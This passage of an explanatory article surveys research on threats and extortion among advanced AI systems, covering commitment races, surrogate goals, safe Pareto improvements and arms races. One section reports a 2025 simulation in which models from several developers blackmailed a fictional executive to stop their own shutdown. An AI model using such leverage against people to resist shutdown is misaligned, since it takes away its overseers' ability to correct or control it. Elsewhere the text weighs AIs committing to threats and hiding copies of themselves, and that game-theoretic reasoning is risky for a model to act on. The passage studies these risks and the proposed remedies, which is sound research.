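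Humans often rely on reputation instead, and a threatener may punish one target to make later threats more credible. But this can also drive away trading partners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts, with little confidence, that the effect on reputation will usually be bad for the threatener. Reputation might also matter less among AIs. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI that had broken a promise could rewrite its goals to regain trust, so it would have less to lose by breaking the promise.

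A threat can cause some harm even when it works. Schelling suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so the threatener can carry out the first few as lessons. He also describes punishments that start mildly and grow, such as a landlord shutting off the utilities instead of evicting a tenant by force. An AI that threatened to create a billion suffering minds might begin with a thousand. Even if all the targets in the model eventually conceded, those minds would already have suffered.

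Other threats might be carried out by mistake. If a threatener can't check whether its target has complied, it may punish a target that did. Several extortionists might also threaten the same target, each with a larger threat than the last, until the target could not satisfy them all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a threat auction but tentatively suggests that it would not work well for the extortionists, since a target facing so many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

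### Blackmail by current AI models

AI models have already made threats in simulations. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic had models play an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Because the threat was to reveal information, this was blackmail in the narrow sense, which Ravid and Raemon's *Blackmail / Extortion* distinguishes from extortion in general.

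Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said that the point of the tests was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The tests show that a model can recognize and use leverage that someone has given it, but they are weak evidence about how often models would make threats in ordinary use.

They are even weaker evidence about an AI civilization. The target was a fictional human who could not read the model's code or threaten it in return, and the model had no way to commit itself to carrying out its threat. Rival AIs might be able to do all three, and their goals might have little in common with those of a language model from 2025.

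### Suffering as a means of threat

A threatener looks for something that its target hates and that it can produce with few resources. If the target is an AI that wants only paperclips, the obvious threat is to destroy paperclips, which hurts nobody, but if the target cares about suffering, the obvious threat is to create suffering. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her resources. She would have no reason to hurt animals if Bob didn't exist.

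Caring about suffering gives an AI a reason to treat its own subjects well, but it also gives extortionists a reason to make others suffer. The concern need not be altruistic, since an AI that cared only about its own citizens' pain could still be extorted through them. A threat can work even if the suffering wouldn't be real, as long as the target believes that the minds in question can feel pain. If they can't, carrying out the threat would waste resources but hurt no one.

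If no powerful agent cares about suffering, threats will take some other form. An AI might threaten to blow up a rival's power stations or erase its archives, and any suffering this caused would be a side effect. Threats to create suffering would also be unattractive if every powerful agent abhorred it, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener too, which would mean a higher *c* in the model. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that agents who share a value can jointly punish anyone who threatens it.

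The most dangerous situation is therefore one in which some powerful agents care about suffering and others don't. This complicates the case for spreading compassion among AIs. Spreading it to only a few more of them might create new targets for extortion, even if universal compassion would leave nobody willing to create suffering.

### Commitment races

A threatener and its target can race to commit, just as players can in a game of Chicken. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains how this could lead to disaster. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and attach no importance to how a situation came about.

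Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it is worried enough about its reputation, because giving in is better for it than having the threat carried out. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has the advantage. B does best to give in if A has already bound itself to punish refusal, but A does best not to threaten if B has already bound itself never to give in. Each would therefore like to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.

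Who has the advantage depends on the order in which the agents learn things. A sophisticated AI might work out a rival's commitments just by thinking, before the two have any contact. It would then be in the weak position of the agent that moves second. Thinking longer can therefore be a disadvantage, so an agent may want to commit while it still knows little about its rivals and has hardly considered which commitments would be wise.

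If both agents do this, their commitments may clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. Both think bullying means demanding more than a fair deal, but they use slightly different mathematical definitions of fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

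The two definitions can easily give different splits. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, B has no use for more than 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each party 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 100 units and B 50, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand a total of about 117 units, and each considers its own demand fair and the other's bullying.

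Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AGI that saw this coming would have reason to commit sooner than is good for the group, because it would weigh the benefit of committing early against the benefit of further thought. He also answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Humans find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI might only have to alter its code, and some AIs might be harder to retaliate against. Humans also do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no authority to stop them.

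Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that this is a big problem. His argument depends on commitments that others can believe and that the agent can't reverse. Schelling also observed that the danger of both sides committing at once discourages each from committing at all.

How to avoid commitment races is still unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent could escape the pressure to commit first by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might at least keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

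A commitment race could also make good values a disadvantage. Kokotajlo warns that an AGI with values like ours might end up fighting agents with many other value systems, and that its makers might wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

### Refusing to give in

People often respond to worries about extortion by arguing that a wise agent would refuse all threats, so nobody would make any. This argument relies on decision theory, the study of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers what its choice will cause from now on, so once it faces a credible threat, it gives up 10 to avoid losing 100. Under timeless or updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy it would want others to predict. The best policy is to refuse if the threatener could have foreseen the refusal and kept quiet.

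But a threatener can reason in the same way. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might commit to refusing, and the threatener might see this and leave it alone. But the threatener might instead commit to punishing refusal, and the target might see that and pay. Perfect prediction doesn't determine which of these happens. The worse predictor can even have an advantage, because it can commit itself and rely on its more perceptive rival to notice.

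Updateless agents might have a reason not to threaten anyone. Before such an agent knows its place in the world, it is as likely to be a victim of extortion as an extortionist, so it might prefer a policy of never using extortion, even if it later could profit from doing so. But this reason holds only if its decision is strongly correlated with other agents' decisions. An AI that expected others to extort it whatever it did would gain nothing by refraining.

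A refusal policy also protects an agent only if threateners know about it. In the same illustration, suppose 95% of targets always refuse and 5% always pay. Threats made at random would lose money, because the share of targets who concede is below the 9% needed to break even. Now suppose the threatener has a test that identifies 90% of those who would pay but wrongly picks out 10% of those who would refuse. Out of 1,000 targets, it would pick 45 who would pay and 95 who would refuse. About 32% of them would concede, so threatening them would be profitable, and the threatener would punish the 95 who refused. A perfect test would pick only the 50 who would pay, so nobody would be punished. Imperfect prediction can therefore lead to more punishment than either perfect prediction or none.

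Potential victims can try to make themselves poor targets. Schelling suggests carrying out an act before anyone can make a threat to deter it, becoming impossible to reach with messages, or seeming too stubborn or confused to respond. They must do this before the threatener commits itself. If the threatener is unconvinced and commits anyway, both sides lose. Every target has an incentive to look stubborn whether or not it is, so a threatener may discount apparent stubbornness.

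AIs could go further by rewriting their goals. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that gives itself an enormous aversion to yielding to blackmail and makes the change public. But it would first have to define blackmail. In their example, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. Refusing to settle for less than $80 is close to blackmail, while asking for $50 seems reasonable, but there is no obvious point between them where blackmail begins. The AGI might also want to remain able to bribe some enemies into becoming allies. If rival AIs define blackmail differently, their vows never to yield become incompatible commitments like those of Kokotajlo's two AGIs.

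Armstrong thinks a general policy of not negotiating with terrorists has served governments fairly well. But according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, all the major Western powers signed a commitment at the G8 not to pay ransoms, and only the United States and the United Kingdom have kept to it. The other governments presumably cared more about the hostages than about their reputation for firmness. A world of AIs could also end up with some targets that give in and others that refuse, and punishments happen in such a mixture.

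Giving in can also do harm. Miller and colleagues describe two AGIs that have agreed to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A more powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. The two agree because they calculate that peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. One of the two, which had once wanted only paperclips, now works to get rid of paperclips. A compassionate AI that kept making concessions might likewise end up serving a cruel or indifferent power.

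### How the number of agents matters

Extra agents create more opportunities for threats. With 5 powers, there are 20 ways to choose a threatener and a target, and with 100 powers there are 9,900. But if the 100 powers divide the same total resources equally, each has a twentieth as much as each of the 5. A threatener then has less to gain from any one target and fewer resources for punishing it. Since punishment uses up resources, the powers' combined resources limit the total harm. The share of all resources that would go into carrying out threats is therefore a better measure of the danger than the number of pairs.

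With more agents, there are also more who can retaliate. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to destroy $10,000 of his money, at a cost of $500 to herself. By the formula above, the threat pays if more than a third of people in Bob's position concede. Now suppose Bob is certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money, at a cost of $1,000 to himself. Carrying out the threat would then cost Alice $2,500, and the threshold rises to about 71%. But if she carried it out anyway, she and Bob would destroy $13,500 in total instead of $10,500.

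Third parties can retaliate on Bob's behalf, though each would rather leave it to someone else. If ten people had $1,000 each instead of Bob having $10,000, Alice might extort them one at a time, as criminals do with ransomware. If they all retaliated together, she would risk as much as before for a smaller gain. But the others might not know about a threat she made to one of them in private. Many weak agents could therefore be easier or harder to extort than one strong agent, depending on how well they coordinate.

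An audience can also make a threatener more determined, just as it can give a leader a reason to fight over something minor. Armstrong explains why extortion works better in some settings than in others by the size of this audience, meaning the other agents that might make or receive such threats. In Armstrong's account of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had no other rivals of comparable power, so neither needed to prove to outsiders that its threats were credible.

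More powers do not necessarily mean more executed threats. If there are only two, neither can impress a third party by carrying out a threat, but no third party can restrain them either. In a large population, carrying out a threat can impress others, but those others might also act together to prevent it. A singleton would more clearly carry out fewer threats, since it has no rivals to fear and could usually take what it wanted without making any.

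### Threats and the value of compromise

Threats are a particular problem for people who hope that many powers with different values could all get most of what they want through deals, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call moral trade. In one example, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each would regard the result as close to the best possible future. Superintelligent advisers could find such deals, and unbreakable contracts could make them safe.

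The same contracts could make threats credible. Forethought argues that even a small risk of executed threats could cancel much of the gains from moral trade. On some moral views, bad things matter more than good things of the same size. Suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than any happiness that could compensate for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of resources goes into carrying out threats and 99% into making good lives, and that each unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit used for good lives does good. The harm would come to 100 and the good to 99, so the future would be slightly worse than nothing.

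Good agents might lose out even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, in which case extortionists could gradually take most of their resources. A legal system might forbid threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all the parties would accept such a system or whether it would last.

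This is a reason for concern about multipolar orders, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't conclude that a single power would be better. They also list concentrated power as an obstacle to moral trade, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. They admit they have not looked into threats in much depth. Little public research on threats exists, partly because people worry that spreading knowledge of the subject could make them more likely. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5–10% of its potential value in expectation. But he says his optimism about trade leaves s-risks aside, which he calls a big caveat.

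The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AIs or by humans with AI help, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Its argument is partly historical, and its main example of the danger of threats is the Cold War. But the superpowers never carried out their nuclear threats against each other, so this example shows that threats can endanger a civilization, but not how often they fail.

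A review of the Center's research agenda in the *Alignment Newsletter* agreed that conflict and threats being carried out were the most plausible route to the worst agential, or deliberate, s-risks. An AI without moral concerns would have no reason to want humans to suffer rather than not exist, but threats could give it one. The reviewer still thought such outcomes were unlikely by default. Another commenter replied that incidental suffering could be astronomical if a civilization spanning many galaxies spent just 0.01% of its resources on activities such as realistic simulations of nature. Threats could therefore be the main cause of deliberate suffering but not of suffering overall.

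The Center does not estimate how often AIs would carry out threats. In the illustrative model, the average harm per target rises from zero to 90 units when the share of targets that concede rises from 5% to 10%. Nobody can predict the behaviour of future AIs that precisely, so a reliable estimate would probably be hard to make.

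## Ways to make threats unprofitable or harmless

Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off, so rival AIs have self-interested reasons to look for a remedy. Whether they find one in time partly determines how much extra suffering a multipolar order contains. Some proposals are meant to make extortion unprofitable, and others to make threats harmless when they fail and are carried out.

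### Surrogate goals

Suppose an AI acts for a principal who wants to prevent suffering. A rival demands energy and threatens to create suffering minds if the AI refuses. Clifton and colleagues mention that such threats could be redirected by building the AI to treat a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it treats a threat to its principal's real values. The rival can then threaten to fill its computers with simulated clouds. The AI is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival simulates clouds instead of creating suffering minds.

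A surrogate goal, such as an aversion to clouds, is a harmless aim that an agent adopts so that anyone making threats will target it instead of what the agent cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name the following year.

In the earlier model, targets lose an average of 90 units per threat to punishment if a tenth of them concede. Perfect surrogate goals would reduce that loss to zero, but targets would still give up resources whenever they conceded, and the threatener would still gain its 0.1 units. Surrogate goals therefore don't stop extortionists from growing richer. They also don't help against a spiteful rival, which wants to hurt its target and would gain nothing from simulating clouds.

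The surrogate goal also must not interfere with the AI's behavior when nobody is making threats. Weather forecasters routinely simulate clouds, and an AI that hated simulated clouds might try to stop the forecasters. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* instead uses the goal of preventing something that hardly ever occurs, a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alternatively, the AI could object to simulated clouds only when someone creates them to carry out a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to distinguish threats from trade.

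### Why the threatener should be no better or worse off

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make extortion neither more nor less attractive. If it made extortion less attractive, threateners would have a reason to punish agents for adopting one. They would aim this punishment at the agent's real values, because an agent that is still deciding whether to adopt a surrogate goal doesn't care about that goal yet.

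The surrogate goal could increase extortion by making it more attractive. Suppose the threatener lost 0.5 units by simulating the clouds, instead of 1. It would then break even if 4.8% of targets conceded, instead of 9.1%, so it would become worthwhile to threaten a population in which 5% concede. But if it lost 2 units by simulating the clouds, it would do better to threaten the real values, and the surrogate goal would be useless.

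In its research agenda on the subject, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly easier to carry out than the original, so that the threatener has a reason to choose it. Making it easier still could compensate for a threatener's doubts about whether the AI cared about the surrogate goal.

But carrying out a threat may harm some threateners more than others, and a target may not know how much. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener that alone knows how much carrying out each kind of threat would damage its reputation. Creating suffering might outrage other powers that would ignore some clouds. A threatener with many trading partners would then much prefer to threaten clouds, while one with none would be indifferent, so no single surrogate goal would be neutral for both. Baumann's earlier essay suggests a rule that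 selects a different surrogate goal for each situation, though he admits that this is difficult.

A threatener might also threaten both the clouds and the real values to increase the pressure. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that a threatener can increase the pressure by threatening to simulate more clouds instead.

### Making the surrogate goal believable

If the rival doubts that the AI minds clouds, it will go back to threatening the AI's real values. The AI can't easily remove this doubt by announcing its new goal. Once it has the goal, it also has a reason to keep quiet, because the news would invite threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it, or to give the AI the goal from the start. AIs that could simulate each other faithfully could check each other's goals themselves.

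The rival must also believe the surrogate goal will last. An AI that had come to hate clouds might protect itself from threats by adopting a second surrogate goal or deleting the first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its new goals. An updateless agent might not have to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of acting as if clouds mattered, to protect what it already cares about.

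With many agents, the choice of surrogate goal becomes a coordination problem. A threat to create suffering puts pressure on every compassionate AI at once. If ten such AIs had ten unrelated surrogate goals, a rival that wanted to extort all of them might find it simpler to threaten suffering. To prevent this, the surrogate goals would have to overlap in the same way as the AIs' real goals. But some AIs might gain by choosing an unusual surrogate goal, because it would attract fewer threats.

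### Tests in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They used 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the first.

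Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) worked best, and a three-step method came a close second. The researchers first asked a model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. They then asked it in a new conversation to translate that threat into an ordinary one, and in a third conversation to respond to the translation. The third conversation did not reveal that the original threat was harmless, so this information could not make the model more likely to refuse.

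The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

These experiments show that developers can build the basic behaviour in an easy setting. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were also from 2023 and 2024. Most importantly, no threatener took part, so the experiments did not test whether a rival would believe that the AI had the surrogate goal. With the three-step method, a rival would have to inspect the surrounding software as well as the model, because an operator could secretly switch off the translation.

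### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how a bargaining game is played that leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the general idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country has a delegate decide whether to demand the desert. By default, both delegates also raise an army, because a country without one would be open to invasion. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

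The two governments could instead tell their delegates to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as being as bad as a war. For example, they might cut the delegates' pay after a clash by as much as they would have after a war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs by default | Payoffs the delegates act on in the modified game | Countries' payoffs in the modified game |
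|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 (war) | −3, −3 | 1, 1 (no war) |
| Only Aliceland's demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates act on the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. Neither government has to predict what the delegates will do. If each delegate demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of this game, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1.

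If the delegates acted on the countries' real payoffs, both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A government that expected to win the desert outright, for a payoff of 2, would then have a reason to reject the change.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option if another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government must also be able to see the other's instructions and make its own depend on them. Otherwise, one could promise to disarm and then attack its unarmed neighbour.

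Safe Pareto improvements avoid a common obstacle to compromise. If each side in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a fixed deal halfway between their demands. Both can accept a safe Pareto improvement, because it changes what happens if they crash without affecting either side's chances of winning.

Players in a game of Chicken don't always have a harmless substitute for the crash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for ways to create one. In its version of Chicken, each player loses 9 units in a crash, and the players' payoffs add up to 6 in every other case. The players agree never to crash and instead play a symbolic game with the same payoffs. If they crash in the symbolic game, they pay a total of 24 units to an outsider who bought the right to this payment beforehand. They still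 have 6 units between them because they didn't really crash, so each ends up with the usual loss of 9. An outsider who expected each player to refuse to swerve one time in six would pay up to two thirds of a unit for this right, and the players would share the price.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Safe Pareto improvements were available much more often when the players could pay each other, but payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt. Random games are at best a rough guide to the disputes AIs would actually have.

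A change that makes conflict less harmful to the parties may not protect anyone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that agree to simulate a war and abide by the result. Both would be better off than if they had fought, since they would save resources. But if the simulation were detailed enough for its soldiers to suffer, the agreement might not prevent much suffering.

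### Whether each agent would agree

An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it fears that being willing to soften a clash would encourage others to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem using programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If two programs' defaults clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both, as long as both are willing to renegotiate and have named the same outcome.

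In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first time slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. With renegotiation, the assistants could fall back on the third slot. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well with some form of renegotiation as without it.

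The agents could still clash over which fallback to use. They can partly solve this by each naming a set of acceptable outcomes and choosing one from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent is then willing to name enough outcomes to guarantee both agents at least the lowest payoff they could each get from any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling example. An agent would therefore lose no more from a clash than from giving in completely. They also show that agents can't always do better.

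These results depend on several assumptions:

- The agents choose their programs independently, and the programs can read each other's code exactly.
- Each agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the outcomes that provide the guarantee.
- An agent that expects to do equally well either way chooses to renegotiate.
- If the agents add options that are at least as good for everyone as the one they would have chosen, their new choice leaves nobody worse off.

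The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, lists several weaknesses in these assumptions. A real AI might announce its commitment first to influence the others. Its rivals might also judge it by crude signs, such as whether it uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder if it does. The Center says unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds when agents don't commit simultaneously, but it hasn't yet checked this carefully.

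### Falling back to another round

Clifton and colleagues suggest layered commitments, which work in a similar way by having agents bargain again whenever their demands clash. If each round had an independent 30% chance of failing, three rounds would all fail only 2.7% of the time.

That estimate is too optimistic, because agents that know there will be another round may take more risks in the first. In the earlier game of Chicken, A could expect 50 units from war if both sides held firm, and 52 from being flexible towards a firm B. Suppose that a clash led to a fallback worth 52 to A instead of to war. Holding firm would then be as good for A as being flexible if B held firm, and would get A 68 units instead of 60 if B was flexible. B would have the same incentive if its fallback were worth 32, which is what it gets by being flexible towards a firm A. Both might then hold firm every time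 and end up with a total of 84 units, which is more than the 80 that war leaves them but less than the 100 they might otherwise have had in peace.

One solution is for each agent to accept the fallback only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without it. But each agent would then have to verify what the other would have demanded without the fallback. AIs that could read each other's code might manage this, though the Center on Long-Term Risk regards it as an open problem. The Center hopes that surrogate goals might avoid the need for such checks, because an AI that really minds clouds still has reason to avoid provoking a rival into simulating them.

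A fallback can be useful even if it isn't peaceful. The Center imagines one AI that demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another that demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their fallback is for both to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They would still fight, but the war would be less destructive.

### Punishing extortion together

Agents could also try to deter extortion by agreeing to punish anyone who attempts it. Baumann mentions that agents with a common surrogate goal might together be powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. Unlike surrogate goals, such an agreement could also stop extortionists from collecting payments.

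Punishing extortionists is hard to organize because each agent would rather leave it to others. Suppose an extortionist takes 5 units of resources a year from each of 100 AIs, and stopping it would take 200 units in total. If all the AIs contributed, each would give 2 units once and save 5 every year. But if 99 contributors would be enough, any one AI could keep its 2 units and still be safe. AIs able to make conditional commitments could each promise to contribute only if all the others did. Then no one could free-ride, but a single ally of the extortionist could block the plan by refusing. Requiring only 90 contributors would prevent that, but every AI would then want to be one of the 10 that contributed nothing.

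The group would also have to detect threats made in private and agree on which demands count as extortion, and it might punish the wrong party. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists mistaken observations among the possible causes of conflict between AIs, and gives the human example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a false report of a nuclear launch. Even if the group got the facts right, its retaliation would add to the harm whenever its threat to retaliate failed to deter, as Bob's threat did.

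A group powerful enough to punish any extortionist could also extort outsiders. The better it became at policing, the more it would resemble a single central enforcer.

### When more credibility makes things worse

Most of these remedies require AIs to prove what they will do, but that ability also makes threats more effective. A partial gain in credibility could therefore backfire, as Clifton and colleagues warn.

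A variation on the earlier model shows how this could happen. The threatener still demands 10 units and loses 1 unit by punishing a refusal, but the harm to the target is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each target knows how much punishment would harm it, but the threatener doesn't. Targets also know how often the threatener carries out failed threats, and they concede if the expected harm is greater than 10.

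| Chance that a failed threat is carried out | Share of targets that concede | Threatener's average gain per threat | Targets' average loss per threat from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | No threats made | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 80% | 7.9 | 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 8.9 | 0.5 |

At 5% credibility, nobody takes the threats seriously, so making them is pointless. At 20%, threats are profitable, but half the targets still refuse, and some of them suffer badly as a result. As credibility rises further, the harm per threat falls, but the profit rises, so threateners may make more threats. Even perfect credibility doesn't eliminate the harm, because punishment would hurt some targets less than giving in. If the threatener also knew how much each target stood to lose, it would threaten only those that would give in, and nobody would be punished.

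Humans can already make some threats credible enough to be profitable, so real AIs wouldn't necessarily start from the top row. But the model suggests that it matters which abilities arrive first. An AI might be able to commit itself to a threat, for instance by building a successor that will carry it out, well before rivals can verify something as subtle as a surrogate goal.

### What has to come first

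An AI probably has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it already minds clouds when it sets its demands, it has something to lose by provoking a rival. If it sets its demands first, knowing that it will soon deflect any threats onto clouds, its demands can be reckless, and rivals may refuse to cooperate for that reason. Baumann also suggests adopting a surrogate goal before vowing to punish extortionists or never to yield to them, so that any retaliation for the vow falls on the surrogate goal.

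Agents can in principle add a safe Pareto improvement or another round of bargaining to almost any strategy, but not to a commitment that rules out changes. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who take the seemingly sensible precaution of forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by making an exception for surrogate goals when no human is left to ask.

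Joint punishment can start later, once enough agents have found each other and agreed on the rules. But it would then come too late to deter a threatener that had already bound itself to go ahead with its threat.

The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort by humans, but thinks early AIs or their developers might close off the option by mistake. AIs with badly chosen goals might also not want to avoid conflict. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. In its researchers' informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

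## Arms races, first strikes and selection for aggression

Surrogate goals and similar remedies make threats less harmful, but they don't help when two AIs fear each other's weapons. That fear can start a war neither side wants. Rivalry can also make agents careless as they hurry to get ahead, and over time it can favour the kinds of agent most willing to do harm.

### The security dilemma and the first strike

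Suppose an AI builds missiles only to deter an attack. Its neighbour can't be sure of that and builds more missiles of its own, which leaves the first AI less safe than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because each side then has more to fear and more reason to attack first, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recount in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*

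A declining power may also attack while it still can, as B did before A's upgrade in the earlier two-round example. Clifton and colleagues suggest that the rising side could prevent this by committing to limit its growth or to compensate the declining one for its weaker bargaining position, if it could make the commitment binding.

A surprise attack can be tempting even when neither side is declining. Suppose A and B are equally strong, dispute 100 units, and would each lose 10 units in a war. If whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of winning, each can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from a surprise attack. No split gives both 60, so each has a reason to attack before the other does. If striking first gives only a 55% chance, each can expect 45 units from attacking, and an even split keeps the peace. In this example, no split can keep the peace once the first striker's chance of winning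 exceeds 60%.

For AIs, the advantage of a surprise attack might depend on how easily one could disable another's computers before it responded. An AI with copies of itself hidden in many places could still retaliate after losing its main data centres, so a rival would gain less by striking first. The AI itself would also have less reason to panic at a false alarm.

The direct harms of a security dilemma are the resources both sides waste on weapons and, if war comes, the destruction and deaths it causes. An extortionist has a reason to choose the harm its target finds hardest to bear, but an AI that attacks out of fear is only trying to remove a danger. Any suffering it causes is a by-product, and a quick victory may cause little.

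### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is how costly or slow attack is compared with defence. Analysts often express it as a ratio, so if an attacker needs forces worth $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio may change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the half-built one. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly to save money, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940.

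Their model of cyberattacks quantifies the effect. A defender's software contains *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. On average, that leaves *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. The table assumes 100 flaws and that both sides put the same effort into finding them.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
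|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 18.75 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 18.75 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more effort by both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Beyond the halfway point it helps the defender, who has repaired so many flaws that few are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the attacker benefits from massing its troops at a weak point until the defender has enough troops to hold every point strongly.

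An AI civilization could search for flaws far more thoroughly than people can, which would put it near the bottom of the table. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and a civilization that kept rewriting its software would add them. Similar search tools would help the defender, because both sides would tend to find the same flaws. AIs of similar design might therefore be safer from each other's cyberattacks than AIs with little in common.

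Missiles probably follow a different pattern. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 200 out of 1,000, so damage grows even if the defender adds interceptors as fast as the attacker adds missiles. A defender could reverse this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drone swarms might manage it because drones can hover and coordinate. Mature AI powers could therefore remain exposed to each other's missiles even after becoming nearly immune to each other's hacking.

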